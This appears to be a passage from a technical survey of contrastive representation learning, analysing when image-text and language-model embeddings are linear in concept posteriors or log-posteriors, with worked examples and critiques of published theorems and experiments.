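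| Model | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute score differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared score differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing gives an attribute accuracy of 0.03. The KL student classified birds slightly better than its teacher, but its embedding contained almost no linearly readable information about the attributes. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of low KL divergence, because the students trained on scores also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the KL student did. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, where the mean canonical correlation was 0.52 for the KL students and about 0.77 for the others.

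Matching all scores also has a drawback. A teacher's scores for very unlikely labels may be noise, and Nielsen and colleagues point out that the student would learn that noise too.

### Independently trained image-text encoders

Gupta and colleagues compared three pairs of trained models. The first pair is OpenAI's CLIP and a CLIP model of the same size trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of image-caption pairs. For the other two pairs, they compared a larger OpenAI CLIP with SigLIP and with FLAVA, another image-text model. The two models in each pair were trained on different data, so the theorem applies only if their optimal scores still agree.

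Gupta and colleagues prove that the scores agree up to a constant if both collections come from one underlying distribution by filtering images and captions separately. The chance of keeping a caption must not depend on its image, and vice versa. This is a strong assumption, and LAION-400M violates it because its makers used CLIP to discard pairs whose image and caption matched poorly. Even so, the trained models had very similar patterns of cosines between images and captions. This is direct evidence that their scores are similar, which the KL divergence could not have guaranteed.

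Unit length narrows down the linear map. Suppose that two models have the same cosines, so that f(x) = M f'(x), now without the division by the temperature. Since both vectors have length 1,

f'(x)ᵀ(MᵀM − I)f'(x) = 0   for every image x

The matrix MᵀM − I is symmetric and has d(d + 1)/2 free entries. With at least that many sufficiently varied images, every entry must be zero, so M is orthogonal (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection). An orthogonal matrix equals its own inverse transpose, so the same matrix applies to images and captions. For d = 512, this requires at least 131,328 images. Oxford-IIIT Pets, the dataset of cat and dog photographs used for the paper's main results, has roughly 7,000, so the theorem does not guarantee that M is orthogonal on that dataset alone.

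The experiments required the map between two models to be orthogonal and measured how well it fit. Gupta and colleagues subtracted the mean embedding from each model's image embeddings, found the orthogonal matrix Q that mapped the first model's embeddings to the second's with the smallest squared error, and added the second model's mean back. The cosine between an image's mapped embedding and its embedding in the second model rose from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9. Some of this increase may come from the added mean, which is the same for all images. Classification is better evidence, because subtracting the mean made little difference to it. Mapped images and mapped class descriptions matched each other about as well as in the original models.

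The same Q, fitted only on images, also brought the caption embeddings much closer together, although the means for captions came from captions. Images from 10 to 15 classes were enough to fit a Q that worked on the remaining classes, and a Q fitted on the pet photographs also worked on Caltech-101, a dataset of everyday objects.

An unrestricted linear map and a small neural network both fitted the image embeddings more closely than Q but did worse on captions. The theorem predicts this for the linear map: if M maps one model's image embeddings to the other's, then (M⁻¹)ᵀ maps the caption embeddings, so applying M to captions is correct only if M is orthogonal. The comparison therefore does not show that the relation between the image embeddings is orthogonal rather than just linear. Gupta and colleagues also did not train probes on the mapped embeddings, so their results don't show how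 well probes can still read fine-grained attributes from them.

### Uniqueness without concepts

The theorem does not refer to latent concepts. Marconato and colleagues note that their linear patterns could hold equally among meaningless strings of characters. Two models can have the same embedding up to a linear map and both be useless for reading a particular concept.

Suppose that the only captions in the dog-and-cat collection are "a dog outdoors" and "something else". One coordinate is then enough to minimize the image-to-caption loss, and the two captions satisfy the diversity condition. For the blurred photograph, the probability of "a dog outdoors" is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which gives an embedding of 2.04 if the two captions have embeddings 1 and 0. A second photograph, with p(dog|x) = 0.8 and p(outdoors|x) = 0.9, has the same caption probabilities and so the same embedding. Every other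 optimal one-coordinate model only rescales this embedding, so no probe on any of these models, linear or otherwise, can return the correct p(dog|x) for both photographs, 0.9 for the first and 0.8 for the second.

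## From pair scores to the log-posterior over concepts

The optimal score equals the PMI up to an offset. To connect it with concepts, assume that the image and the caption are independent given the configuration c, as in the generative model of the first section. Bayes' rule gives p(x|c) = p(c|x)p(x)/p(c), and likewise for the caption. Substituting both into p(x, y) = Σ_c p(x|c) p(y|c) p(c) and dividing by p(x)p(y) leaves

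PMI(x, y) = log Σ_c p(c|x) p(c|y) / p(c)

The caption "a dog" does not mention the place, so each of the two dog configurations has probability 0.5 given this caption. For the blurred photograph, the sum is (0.72 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 0.5)/0.25 = 1.8, so the PMI is 0.59. The direct calculation, log(0.9/0.5), gives the same number.

The independence assumption requires the list of concepts to include everything that image and caption share. If some captions name the breed but the list contains only animal and place, photographs of poodles and the word "poodle" occur together more often than the formula predicts. A complete list may contain far more concepts than anyone wants to probe for.

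The ratio inside the logarithm is an inner product of an image vector, with entries p(c|x), and a caption vector, with entries p(c|y)/p(c). But the score has to match the logarithm of this ratio, and the logarithm of a sum usually can't be separated into an inner product of an image vector and a caption vector in the same way. It can when only one term of the sum is nonzero.

### Captions that fix the configuration

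Li, Ying and colleagues prove a result of this kind for contrastive training with two encoders, in the latent-class case mentioned earlier, where one of the two inputs reveals the class with certainty. The classes correspond to the configurations here, and the optimal embedding of the other input spans their log-posteriors, up to constants. In the paper's example, a clean picture of a cat reveals the class and the caption may be noisy, so the caption embedding contains the log-posteriors. PMI is symmetric in image and caption, so the result also holds with the roles exchanged. The caption then has to reveal the configuration for the image embedding to contain log p(c|x).

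Let c_y be the configuration that caption y describes. Then p(c|y) is 1 for c_y and 0 for every other configuration, and the formula reduces to

PMI(x, y) = log p(c_y|x) − log p(c_y)

Write c_j for the configuration that the anchor caption y_j describes. The difference between two captions' scores for the same image is

s(x, y_j) − s(x, y_0) = log [ p(c_j|x) / p(c_0|x) ] − log [ p(c_j) / p(c_0) ]

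Each score difference is therefore the log-odds between two configurations, minus a constant. The left side equals f(x)·[g(y_j) − g(y_0)], where f(x) again includes the division by the temperature. With d anchor differences that satisfy the diversity condition, inverting their matrix gives

f(x) = A log p(c|x) + b

Here log p(c|x) stands for the column of all ℓ log-probabilities, A is a d × ℓ matrix, and b contains the prior log-odds.

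In the dog-and-cat collection, with captions that name both the animal and the place, two coordinates are enough for the image-to-caption loss:

| Caption | Caption vector | Score with the photograph's vector (2.20, 1.39) |
|---|---|---|
| cat, indoors | (0, 0) | 0 |
| dog, indoors | (1, 0) | 2.20 |
| cat, outdoors | (0, 1) | 1.39 |
| dog, outdoors | (1, 1) | 3.58 |

These scores are the log-odds against "cat, indoors" from the first section, and they exceed the PMI values by 2.53 for all four captions. With "cat, indoors" as y_0, "dog, indoors" as y_1 and "cat, outdoors" as y_2, the differences between caption vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the matrix to invert is the identity. Because the four configurations are equally common, b is zero. With the configurations in the order dog outdoors, dog indoors, cat outdoors, cat indoors, the rows of A are (0, 1, 0, −1) and (0, 0, 1, −1). The photograph's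 log-probabilities are −0.329, −1.715, −2.526 and −3.912, so the first row gives −1.715 + 3.912 = 2.197 and the second gives −2.526 + 3.912 = 1.386.

The caption "dog, outdoors" was not an anchor, and its score is correct only because the posterior is factorised. Suppose another picture shows either a dog outdoors or a cat indoors, with probability 0.48 each, and the other two configurations have probability 0.02 each. The log-odds of "dog, indoors" and of "cat, outdoors" against "cat, indoors" are both −3.18, so two coordinates would give "dog, outdoors" a score of −6.36, although its log-odds is 0. With three coordinates, each caption other than "cat, indoors" gets its own axis, and f(x) lists the three log-odds correctly. In the same way, ℓ − 1 coordinates are enough for any posterior over ℓ configurations.

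Real captions are sometimes wrong or ambiguous. Li, Ying and colleagues extend their result to an input that reveals the class with probability at least 1 − δ. With the caption in this role, and c_y now the most probable configuration given the caption,

PMI(x, y) = log p(c_y|x) − log p(c_y) + log p(c_y|y) + e(x, y)

The third term depends only on the caption, so b can absorb it. The error e(x, y) comes from the other terms of the sum and is never negative. If π_min is the smallest prior probability of any configuration, their upper bound on the error is −log(1 − αδ/π_min), provided that δ is below π_min/α. For this bound they cite their assumption that p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)) never exceeds α. But the step needs a lower bound on this ratio, which must be at least 1/α for every pair. Their assumption allows pairs that almost never occur together, and the error is largest for those pairs.

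Suppose one in a hundred captions is wrong, so that the probability of a dog outdoors given "cat, indoors" is 0.01, as is the probability of a cat indoors given "dog, outdoors". For the blurred photograph, the two captions' scores then differ by 3.27, while the log-odds of the configurations is 3.58. For a sharp photograph with p(dog|x) = p(outdoors|x) = 0.99, the scores differ by 4.59, while the log-odds is 9.19. The difference cannot exceed log 99, or 4.60, for any photograph. A small rate of caption errors therefore has little effect on the score difference for uncertain images, but makes it much smaller than the log-odds for clear ones.

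### The theorem for next-word prediction

Liu and colleagues aim for a more general result, in which y need not reveal the configuration by itself. They prove it for language models, where x is the text so far and y is the next word. Since x and y are independent given c, every configuration satisfies

p(y|x) p(c|x, y) = p(c|x) p(y|c)

Take logarithms and average both sides over c with weights p(c|y). The term log p(y|x) does not depend on c, so averaging leaves it unchanged, and

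log p(y|x) = Σ_c p(c|y) log p(c|x) + b_y − h_y

b_y = Σ_c p(c|y) log p(y|c)

h_y = Σ_c p(c|y) log p(c|x, y)

The first term is linear in the log-posterior because averaging moves the logarithm inside the sum. The term b_y is a constant for each word, and the remainder, h_y, depends on both x and y.

The network computes p(y|x) as a softmax of f(x)·g(y), so its log p(y|x) equals f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x). Subtracting the equation for an anchor word y_0 from the equation for y_j removes Z(x). The previous section used L for the matrix of embedding differences g(y_j) − g(y_0). Liu and colleagues call that matrix L̂, and use L for a matrix of differences between posteriors:

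L_{j,i} = p(c_i|y_j) − p(c_i|y_0)

It has a row for each anchor word and a column for each configuration. Let β be the vector of differences b_(y_j) − b_(y_0), and h the vector of differences h_(y_j) − h_(y_0). The d equations together read L̂ᵀf(x) = L log p(c|x) + β − h, and since the diversity condition makes L̂ invertible,

f(x) = A log p(c|x) + b − (L̂ᵀ)⁻¹h,   with A = (L̂ᵀ)⁻¹L and b = (L̂ᵀ)⁻¹β

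This equation is exact as long as all the logarithms are finite. L records how much each anchor word changes the probability of each configuration, and L̂ records how the anchor words differ in embedding space. If each word fixes a configuration, row j of L contains a 1 for c_j and a −1 for c_0, which gives the matrix A of the dog-and-cat example. (Whether one can get back from f(x) to the log-posterior depends on the rank of A.)

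What remains is to show that the last term is negligible. Liu and colleagues measure how much uncertainty is left once both x and y are available:

ε = 1 − p(c*|x, y)

where c* is the most probable configuration given both. Their theorem has two parts. For ε = 0 the remainder is zero, and f(x) = A log p(c|x) + b holds exactly. As ε approaches zero the formula holds approximately, under two further conditions:

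- **Total variation.** The total variation distance between p(c|y_j) and p(c|y_0), which is half the sum of the absolute values in row j of L, must shrink faster than 1/|log ε|.
- **Coverage.** For every configuration, log p(c|x, y_j) and log p(c|x, y_0) must differ by less than some η that also goes to zero.

The proof of the approximate part splits the difference between the two remainders into a sum where the weights differ and a sum where the logarithms differ:

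h_j = Σ_c [p(c|y_j) − p(c|y_0)] log p(c|x, y_j) + Σ_c p(c|y_0) [log p(c|x, y_j) − log p(c|x, y_0)]

The first sum is at most 2 TV |log ε|, where TV is the total variation distance, assuming its logarithms are no larger than about |log ε|. The coverage condition limits the second sum to η. Liu and colleagues defend the total variation condition by arguing that a word usually depends on few concepts, while each concept can lead to many different words. They concede that the condition is hard to verify and that a more general one might replace it.

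*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a variant of the theorem, again for language models only. The variant requires that x alone almost determines the configuration, meaning that the conditional entropy of c given x approaches zero, and it keeps a total variation condition. Its conclusion replaces the log-probabilities of whole configurations with those of the individual concepts, stacked in one column. For twenty binary concepts, this column has 40 entries instead of more than a million.

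### From words to captions

*A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2025) interprets contrastive training as fitting the conditional distributions of captions given images and of images given captions. Both are softmax models over inner products, so the algebra of the previous subsection applies to image-text encoders with few changes.

The first change concerns how common each caption is. A language model's score has to include the frequency of a word, while the contrastive model's distribution p(y) exp s(x, y) / Z(x) already contains p(y) as a factor. Subtracting log p(y) from both sides of the averaged equation changes only b_y, which becomes

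b_y = Σ_c p(c|y) log [ p(y|c) / p(y) ] = Σ_c p(c|y) log [ p(c|y) / p(c) ]

This is the KL divergence of the caption's posterior from the prior, which measures how specific the caption is. It equals −log p(c_y) when the caption fixes its configuration, which matches the earlier formula. The matrix A and the remainder stay the same.

The normalising term Z(x) and the free offset a(x) cancel in score differences, as they did in the uniqueness proof. Unit length is harder to handle because the extra coordinates that bring every embedding to length 1, as in the earlier square-root construction, are not linear in the log-posterior. With these coordinates added, the differences between caption embeddings no longer span the whole space, so f(x) = A log p(c|x) + b can hold only for the part of f(x) that lies in their span.

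A language model also normalises over its whole vocabulary, whereas CLIP, as Stuart and Wolf point out, uses averages over the mismatched pairs in a finite sample. The batch size does not change the optimum, as shown earlier, but the choice of mismatched captions can. If they come from a distribution q(y) other than p(y), the best score becomes log [p(y|x)/q(y)] + a(x), and the change again affects only b. But some training methods pick difficult mismatched captions separately for each image. Then q also depends on x, and the score differences contain an extra term, log [q(y_0|x)/q(y_j|x)], that cannot be absorbed into b.

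### Captions that leave something open

The theorem's first part covers cases where image and caption together determine the configuration c*. The proof sets the remainder to zero on the grounds that log p(c*|x, y) = log 1 = 0 in these cases. This step is valid only if the caption alone rules out every configuration except c*, because h_y averages log p(c|x, y) over all configurations with weights p(c|y). A caption that allows other configurations gives positive weight to ones that the image rules out, and for these the logarithm is minus infinity.

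The effect appears before ε reaches zero. Suppose y_0 is "cat, indoors", y_1 is "a dog", and three photographs all have p(dog|x) = 0.9 but differ in how clearly they show an outdoor scene. The concepts are again independent given the image. The caption "a dog" leaves only the place uncertain, so its ε is 1 − p(outdoors|x). For "cat, indoors", ε is zero because the caption specifies both the animal and the place.

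| p(outdoors given x) | ε for "a dog" | True score difference | Linear part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.11 | 2.20 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.11 | 3.80 | 2.31 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 10.71 | 6.11 | 4.61 |

The linear part includes the constant from β, and the remainder is the true value minus the linear part. As ε falls, the remainder grows without limit.

No other choice of A and b would repair this for all photographs. Apart from a constant, the true score difference is

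log p(dog|x) − log p(cat|x) − log p(indoors|x)

When the posterior factorises, the log-probability of a configuration is the log-probability of its animal plus that of its place. Any weighted sum of configuration log-probabilities therefore gives the animals and the places the same total weight. The expression here gives the animals a total weight of 0 and the places −1, so it cannot be written as such a sum. It is still linear in the log-probabilities of the individual concepts, so the form of the result in *Concept Component Analysis* is exact in this example, even for photographs where the place is uncertain.

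Comparing captions that are vague about the same thing avoids the problem. For both "a dog" and "a cat", h_y is half of log p(outdoors|x) plus half of log p(indoors|x), so it cancels and the score difference is 2.20 for all three photographs. The remainder therefore depends on how the anchor captions differ, and a small ε is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small remainder.

### Similar posteriors and diversity

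The total variation condition excludes the example with the growing remainder, because "a dog" and "cat, indoors" have a total variation distance of 1, the largest possible. But it also excludes the one case in which the formula is certainly exact, because any two captions that fix different configurations also have a distance of 1.

It also works against the diversity that the theorem needs, because the total variation distance limits the linear term as well as the remainder. Entry j of L log p(c|x) is at most this distance times the gap between the largest and smallest log-probabilities. If the image almost determines the configuration, this gap can be about |log ε|, and then the condition that sends the remainder to zero sends the linear term to zero too. The two requirements are still formally compatible, since L̂ can be invertible however small its entries are.

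Consider a single concept, with dogs and cats equally common, and two very vague captions. Given one of them the probability of a dog is 0.505, and given the other it is 0.495, so the total variation distance is 0.01. A one-dimensional model whose caption embeddings differ by 0.01 then has the following optimal image embeddings, with the offset between the scores chosen so that b = 0:

| p(dog given x) | Log-odds of dog | Linear term | True score difference | f(x) |
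|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.0220 | 0.0160 | 1.60 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0460 | 0.0196 | 1.96 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 0.0921 | 0.0200 | 2.00 |

The remainder, the gap between the third and fourth columns, is never more than 0.08, but it is 27% of the linear term for the first photograph, 57% for the second and 78% for the third. Making the captions still more alike shrinks both columns by about the same factor, so these percentages stay almost unchanged. If the total variation distance falls like 1/(log ε)² as the photographs become clearer, the example meets all the conditions for the approximate part of the theorem, but the relative error still grows.

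The proof shows that h approaches zero, but the formula for f(x) contains (L̂ᵀ)⁻¹h. In the example, the inverse of L̂ is 100, so a remainder of 0.0721 becomes an error of 7.21 in the embedding. If L̂ is held at a fixed size, the remainder is not magnified in this way, but then f(x) hardly varies between images, and the approximation is accurate only because both sides are nearly constant.

The embedding in the last column levels off at 2 because it is almost exactly 2(2p(dog|x) − 1). For these vague captions, it is linear in the probability, not in the log-odds, so a linear probe on it could not return 0.9, 0.9999 and the values in between all correctly.

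The formula f(x) = A log p(c|x) + b is therefore well supported when each anchor caption determines the configuration, or comes close enough to keep the error e(x, y) small for the images being considered. The more general conditions on image and caption together do not guarantee it.

### Simulations

Liu and colleagues tested their theorem on artificial data with known concepts. They generated random directed acyclic graphs in which each node was a binary concept and each arrow ran from a concept to one it influenced. They drew the probability of each concept given its parents uniformly between 0.2 and 0.8. They encoded each configuration of concepts as a vector with a single 1, applied a random permutation to it, and converted the result into a string of binary observed variables. They then trained a network to predict a hidden part of the string from the rest, imitating next-word prediction.

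Liu and colleagues measured success by training linear classifiers on the learned embeddings of data pairs that differed in one concept, relying on the theorem's corollary about linear probes. In one experiment, they kept the number of concepts fixed and increased the number of observed variables, so that the observations determined the concepts more closely, and classification accuracy rose. In another, they varied the number of concepts and the density of the graph, with an expected one, two or three arrows per node. The results were consistent across all three graph types, which fits the theorem, since it assumes nothing about how concepts depend on one another.

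Rising accuracy is weak evidence for the log-posterior formula, though, because additional observed variables make the concepts easier to predict for any method, including one whose embedding is linear in the posterior itself. Accuracy is also the same whether the log-odds is correctly 9.21 or has levelled off at 2. Because the simulation fixes all the probabilities, one could compute log p(c|x) exactly for small graphs and measure how well a linear function of it predicts the embedding.

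Li, Ying and colleagues came closer to such a test with synthetic data from their latent-class model, where one input reveals the class. Contrastive training recovered the functions their theorem predicts, and the embeddings effectively used as many dimensions as there were classes.

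## When the embedding is linear in the posterior itself

The log-posterior formula needs captions that come close to fixing the configuration, because the score has to match the logarithm of a sum. Without the logarithm this difficulty disappears. The ratio of p(x,y) to p(x)p(y), whose logarithm is the PMI, equals

r(x, y) = Σ_c p(c|x) p(c|y) / p(c)

This is an inner product of an image vector and a caption vector, however vague the caption is. Methods that work with r instead of log r can therefore give an embedding that is linear in the posterior itself:

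f(x) = B p(c|x) + b

### Reading a probability with linear regression

This form suits single concepts because a marginal probability is a sum of joint probabilities. For the blurred photograph, p(dog|x) = 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.9, which is the inner product of the posterior with (1, 1, 0, 0). If some linear combination of the rows of B equals this vector, then some w and w_0 give w·f(x) + w_0 = p(dog|x) for every image, even if the posterior does not factorise.

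Linear regression finds these weights by minimising the mean squared error, or Brier score, with dogs labelled 1 and cats 0. Of all functions of the image, p(dog|x) minimises this error, and the regression can represent it here because it is linear in the embedding.

A logistic probe on the same embedding generally fails to recover the posterior, because its log-odds have to be linear in the embedding. Suppose the embedding has a single coordinate equal to p(dog|x), which takes the values 0.01, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.99 equally often. The logistic probe with the lowest cross-entropy outputs about 0.04, 0.07, 0.93 and 0.96, while linear regression returns all four probabilities exactly. If the coordinate were the log-odds instead, only the logistic probe would be exact.

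### Odds against landmark documents

Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models*, obtained an embedding of this kind for text. They split documents in half and train a network to tell two halves of the same document from halves of two different documents, with both kinds of pair equally common. The loss is the squared error, so the best output for a pair is the probability q that the halves belong together. The odds q/(1 − q) are then exactly the ratio r. Next they choose M landmark documents l_1, ..., l_M and embed a document x as its list of odds against them:

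φ(x) = ( r(x, l_1), ..., r(x, l_M) )

In the simplest case, each document has one of K topics, and its two halves are independent given the topic. Here c is the topic, so coordinate j of φ(x) is a sum of the topic posteriors p(k|x), weighted by p(k|l_j)/p(k). If the M × K matrix of these weights has rank K, a linear map recovers the whole posterior from φ(x).

Captions can serve as landmarks for images in the same way. In the dog-and-cat collection, the caption "a dog" has weights (2, 2, 0, 0), so the blurred photograph's odds with this caption are 1.8, and half of this, 0.9, is p(dog|x). The caption doesn't specify the place, which caused the growing remainder in the log-posterior formula but causes no error here. Adding "a cat", "outdoors" and "indoors" as landmarks gives a weight matrix of rank 3, which is enough to recover p(dog|x) and p(outdoors|x) but not the joint probability of a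 dog outdoors.

This also suggests a way to use a trained CLIP model. At the optimum of the two-directional loss, its scores are PMI plus a constant, so exponentiating an image's scores against a set of landmark captions gives r times a constant. A linear regression on these exponentials could then recover posteriors even if f(x) is linear in neither p(c|x) nor its logarithm. With the one-directional loss, the offset a(x) would scale each image's exponentials by a different factor, so one would first have to divide them by the average of exp s(x, y) over all captions.

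### Documents that mix topics

Most documents concern more than one topic, so Tosh and colleagues describe a document by a vector w of topic shares. Each word is generated by sampling a topic according to w, then sampling the word from that topic's distribution. Each word of a landmark l therefore contributes a factor Σ_k w_k p(word|k) to p(l|w), so p(l|w) is a polynomial in w whose degree is the number of words in l. The odds r(x, l) are the posterior mean of this polynomial given x, divided by p(l).

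Their theorem assumes that every topic has an anchor word, here meaning a word that no other topic produces, and that documents mixing all the topics occur with positive probability. For any degree m, there are (K + m)!/(K! m!) landmarks, made only of anchor words, such that a linear function of φ(x) gives the posterior mean of any polynomial in w of degree up to m. For example, a landmark with two copies of the first topic's anchor word and one of the second's has probability proportional to w_1²w_2, so its coordinate is proportional to the posterior mean of that monomial. Every polynomial is a weighted sum of monomials, so a linear function of the coordinates gives its posterior mean.

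If the probability of a label depends only on the topic shares, through such a polynomial, a linear regression on φ(x) returns the label's posterior exactly. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function of w, but the number of landmarks needed grows quickly with the degree. For 20 topics, degree 1 takes 21 landmarks, degree 2 takes 231 and degree 3 takes 1,771.

The guarantee for imperfect networks is weaker. Tosh and colleagues bound the squared error of the best linear readout by the network's own squared error plus a term of order 1/√M, all multiplied by a factor that includes 1/(1 − q_max)⁴, where q_max is an upper limit on the network's outputs. Odds are sensitive to errors when the output q is near 1, since raising q from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the odds from 49 to 99. At q_max = 0.99, the value of 1/(1 − q_max)⁴ is 100 million, though Tosh and colleagues suspect that the bound's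 dependence on q_max is not tight.

Tosh and colleagues tested the landmark embedding on artificial documents with 20 topics, a vocabulary of 5,000 words and about 30 words per document. They trained the networks on between 600,000 and 6 million documents. For each test document, they computed the odds against 1,000 landmarks, inverted the true weight matrix to get a topic posterior, and checked whether its most probable topic was correct. Accuracy was high when the topics were distinct and fell as they became more alike. It rose with more data or a larger network. These results show that the odds contained information about the topic, but not how accurate the recovered probabilities were, because the test checked only the most probable topic.

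In their experiment on real text, a set of news articles in four categories, Tosh and colleagues trained two networks with a logistic loss so that the inner product f_1(x)·f_2(x') approached the PMI. They used f_1(x) as the embedding, without landmarks. A linear classifier on this embedding beat classifiers on word counts, fitted topic models and averaged word vectors, especially when there were few labels. To connect this embedding with the theorem, they use the approximation exp(s) ≈ 1 + s, which makes φ(x) roughly a linear function of f_1(x) plus a constant.

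The approximation is good only for scores near zero, like those of the two very vague captions in the previous section. The blurred photograph has a PMI of 1.06 with "dog, outdoors", for which the approximation gives 2.06 instead of 2.88. Its PMI with "cat, indoors" is −2.53, for which the approximation gives −1.53 instead of 0.08.

### A loss that fits the ratio

The landmark embedding needs one coordinate per landmark. One can avoid this by training the inner product itself to equal r. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, introduced a loss that does so. They use a single encoder and take two random alterations of the same picture, such as crops or colour changes, as a matched pair. With separate encoders for images and captions, their loss becomes

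L(f, g) = −2 E_matched[ f(x)·g(y) ] + E_mismatched[ (f(x)·g(y))² ]

To see what it fits, expand the mean squared difference between f(x)·g(y) and r(x, y) over mismatched pairs. The cross term contains the average of r(x, y) f(x)·g(y) over mismatched pairs. Since r(x, y)p(x)p(y) = p(x, y), this is the average of f(x)·g(y) over matched pairs. Hence

E_mismatched[ (f(x)·g(y) − r(x, y))² ] = L(f, g) + E_mismatched[ r(x, y)² ]

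The last term does not depend on the encoders. With enough coordinates, the loss is therefore lowest when f(x)·g(y) = r(x, y), with no free offset. If d captions have linearly independent embeddings, inverting the matrix of these embeddings shows that f(x) is a linear function of p(c|x). This holds even if the captions are vague or sometimes wrong.

The price is dimension. The PMI of twenty binary concepts that are independent given each image needs only 21 coordinates, whereas r can need one for each of the million configurations. The dog-and-cat collection, with captions that name both concepts, shows what happens when there are too few. Let m_1 = 2p(dog|x) − 1 and m_2 = 2p(outdoors|x) − 1. Let y_1 be 1 for captions that name a dog and −1 for captions that name a cat, and let y_2 do the same for outdoors and indoors. If the posterior is factorised,

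r(x, y) = (1 + m_1y_1)(1 + m_2y_2) = 1 + m_1y_1 + m_2y_2 + m_1m_2y_1y_2

For the blurred photograph and "dog, outdoors", this is 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.48 = 2.88, or 0.72/0.25.

If m_1 and m_2 also vary independently from image to image, the four terms are the singular value decomposition of r, and the weight of each term is the root mean square of its image part. The product m_1m_2 has the smallest weight, so a model with three coordinates drops it and keeps 1, m_1 and m_2. Linear regression can still recover both concept posteriors exactly. This does not always hold with more concepts. If two clearly visible concepts each have weight 0.9, their product has weight 0.81, so the model keeps the product before a faint concept with weight 0.5. The faint concept may then be missing from the embedding.

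Another problem is that a squared error gives enormous influence to pairs with large ratios, and a caption with probability one in 400 million can have a ratio of up to 400 million. In their experiments, HaoChen and colleagues limited the length of the embeddings so that no inner product could exceed 10, which prevents the networks from representing larger ratios.

Linear classifiers on the resulting encoders reached 92.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.6% for SimCLR, a method that uses the standard contrastive loss on altered pictures. On ImageNet, they reached 67.0%, compared with 66.5% for SimCLR. The classifiers used an earlier layer of the network than the one the loss applies to, so these numbers don't test whether the embedding is linear in the posterior.

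The paper's main theorem also concerns accuracy. Two alterations of one picture are usually not independent given its class, so HaoChen and colleagues replace this assumption with one about a graph that connects two altered pictures if they could come from the same original. Suppose one can identify the class of an altered picture except with probability a, and that however the graph is divided into d/2 parts, at least one part has a share ρ or more of its connections leading outside it. If d is at least twice the number of classes, the error rate of the best linear classifier is then at most of order a/ρ², up to logarithmic factors.

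This bound is useful when a is close to zero, which is also when the class posteriors are nearly all 0 or 1. One of the paper's lemmas shows that multiplying each picture's embedding by its own positive number leaves the predicted classes unchanged. But this scaling would change the probabilities that a linear regression predicts from the embeddings.

### When the image reveals its class

The standard loss can also produce an embedding that is linear in the posterior. Return to the latent-class model of Li, Ying and colleagues, but let the image, not the caption, reveal the hidden class z, which takes K values. If z_x is the class of image x, the PMI is log p(z_x|y) − log p(z_x). Since p(z=k|x) is 1 for k = z_x and 0 otherwise, this is the same as

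PMI(x, y) = Σ_k p(z=k|x) log [ p(z=k|y) / p(z=k) ]

The right side is an inner product with K terms. The optimal score requires functions of the image that span the same space as the class posteriors p(z=k|x), and functions of the noisy input, here the caption, that again span the log-posteriors. The two encoders therefore represent different functions of the posterior, although they train on the same loss.

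The result is weaker than it looks for the image encoder, because its posteriors are all 0 or 1. "Linear in the posterior" then means only that images of the same class share an embedding. An embedding linear in the square of the posterior, for example, would fit equally well.

Li, Ying and colleagues also give a K-term score for images that leave slight doubt about their class, but this score uses only the most probable class. Photographs with p(dog|x) = 0.99 and 0.999 would have the same embedding, so no probe could distinguish their probabilities.

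They tested the model on synthetic data with 8 latent classes of unequal frequency. Each class had a random centre in each of two 16-dimensional input spaces. The inputs on the clean side, corresponding to images, scattered around their centres with a standard deviation of 0.35, and those on the noisy side, corresponding to captions, with a standard deviation of 1. Because the exact posteriors are known, Li, Ying and colleagues could fit linear regressions from the trained embeddings to the predicted functions:

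| Encoder | Predicted function | R² of linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| Clean side | class posterior | about 0.97 |
| Noisy side | log-posterior minus log-prior | about 0.93 |

R², the share of the variance that the regression explains, rose as the embedding dimension grew and levelled off once the dimension reached about 8, the number of classes, as the theory predicts.

The value for the noisy side is direct evidence for the log-posterior formula, because noisy inputs often leave the class uncertain. On the clean side, the posteriors were close to 0 or 1, so 0.97 mostly measures how well the embedding separates the classes. The experiment did not try the log-posterior on the clean side or the posterior on the noisy side, so it doesn't show how much worse either would fit.

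### Noise on both sides

Photographs can be blurred and captions vague at the same time. Take a single concept, with dogs and cats equally common, and let m = 2p(dog|x) − 1 and n = 2p(dog|y) − 1. The ratio is then 1 + mn. For two captions with n = ν and n = −ν, the difference between their optimal scores under the standard loss is

log [ (1 + νm) / (1 − νm) ]

If the captions are certain, ν is 1 and the difference is the log-odds of dog. If they are almost uninformative, ν is close to 0 and the difference is about 2νm, which is linear in the posterior. For values of ν in between, the difference is linear in neither the posterior nor the log-odds. For example, when captions are right nine times in ten (ν = 0.8), the difference grows by 1.52 as p(dog|x) rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and by another 0.60 as it rises to 0.99. A function with the same growth in the first step would grow by 0.34 in the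 second if it were linear in the posterior, and by 1.65 if it were linear in the log-odds.

Li, Ying and colleagues study a two-class Gaussian mixture whose PMI has this form, log(1 + mn). Its series expansion, mn − (mn)²/2 + (mn)³/3 − ..., contains every power of m, so no finite-dimensional embedding reproduces it exactly. Their trained networks still reached a very low excess loss with a few coordinates: 0.0099 with one, 0.0005 with two and 0.00002 with four.

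An input is noisy if it leaves the configuration uncertain. When both the image and the caption are noisy, the standard loss generally doesn't make the embedding linear in either the posterior or its logarithm. The table lists what each method gives at its optimum, with enough coordinates and sufficiently varied captions.

| Noisy side | Method | Image representation is linear in |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | standard loss | log p(c given x) |
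| Caption only | standard loss | p(c given x), which is always 0 or 1 |
| Both | standard loss | neither exactly |
| Either or both | spectral loss | p(c given x) |
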